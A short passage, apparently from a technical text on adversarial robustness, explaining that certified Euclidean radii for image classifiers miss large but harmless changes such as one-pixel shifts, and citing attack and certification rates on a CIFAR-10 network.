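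The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in Euclidean length, but many changes that look harmless are large. For example, moving a thin white line, 20 pixels tall, sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels completely. That is a change of length about 6.3, four times the larger of the two standard radii for MNIST. Rotations, blurring and changes in lighting can be even larger.

Beyond the certified radius, the prediction may or may not change. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded on at least 33.4% of the test images at radius 0.141. Another 20.5% had neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example.
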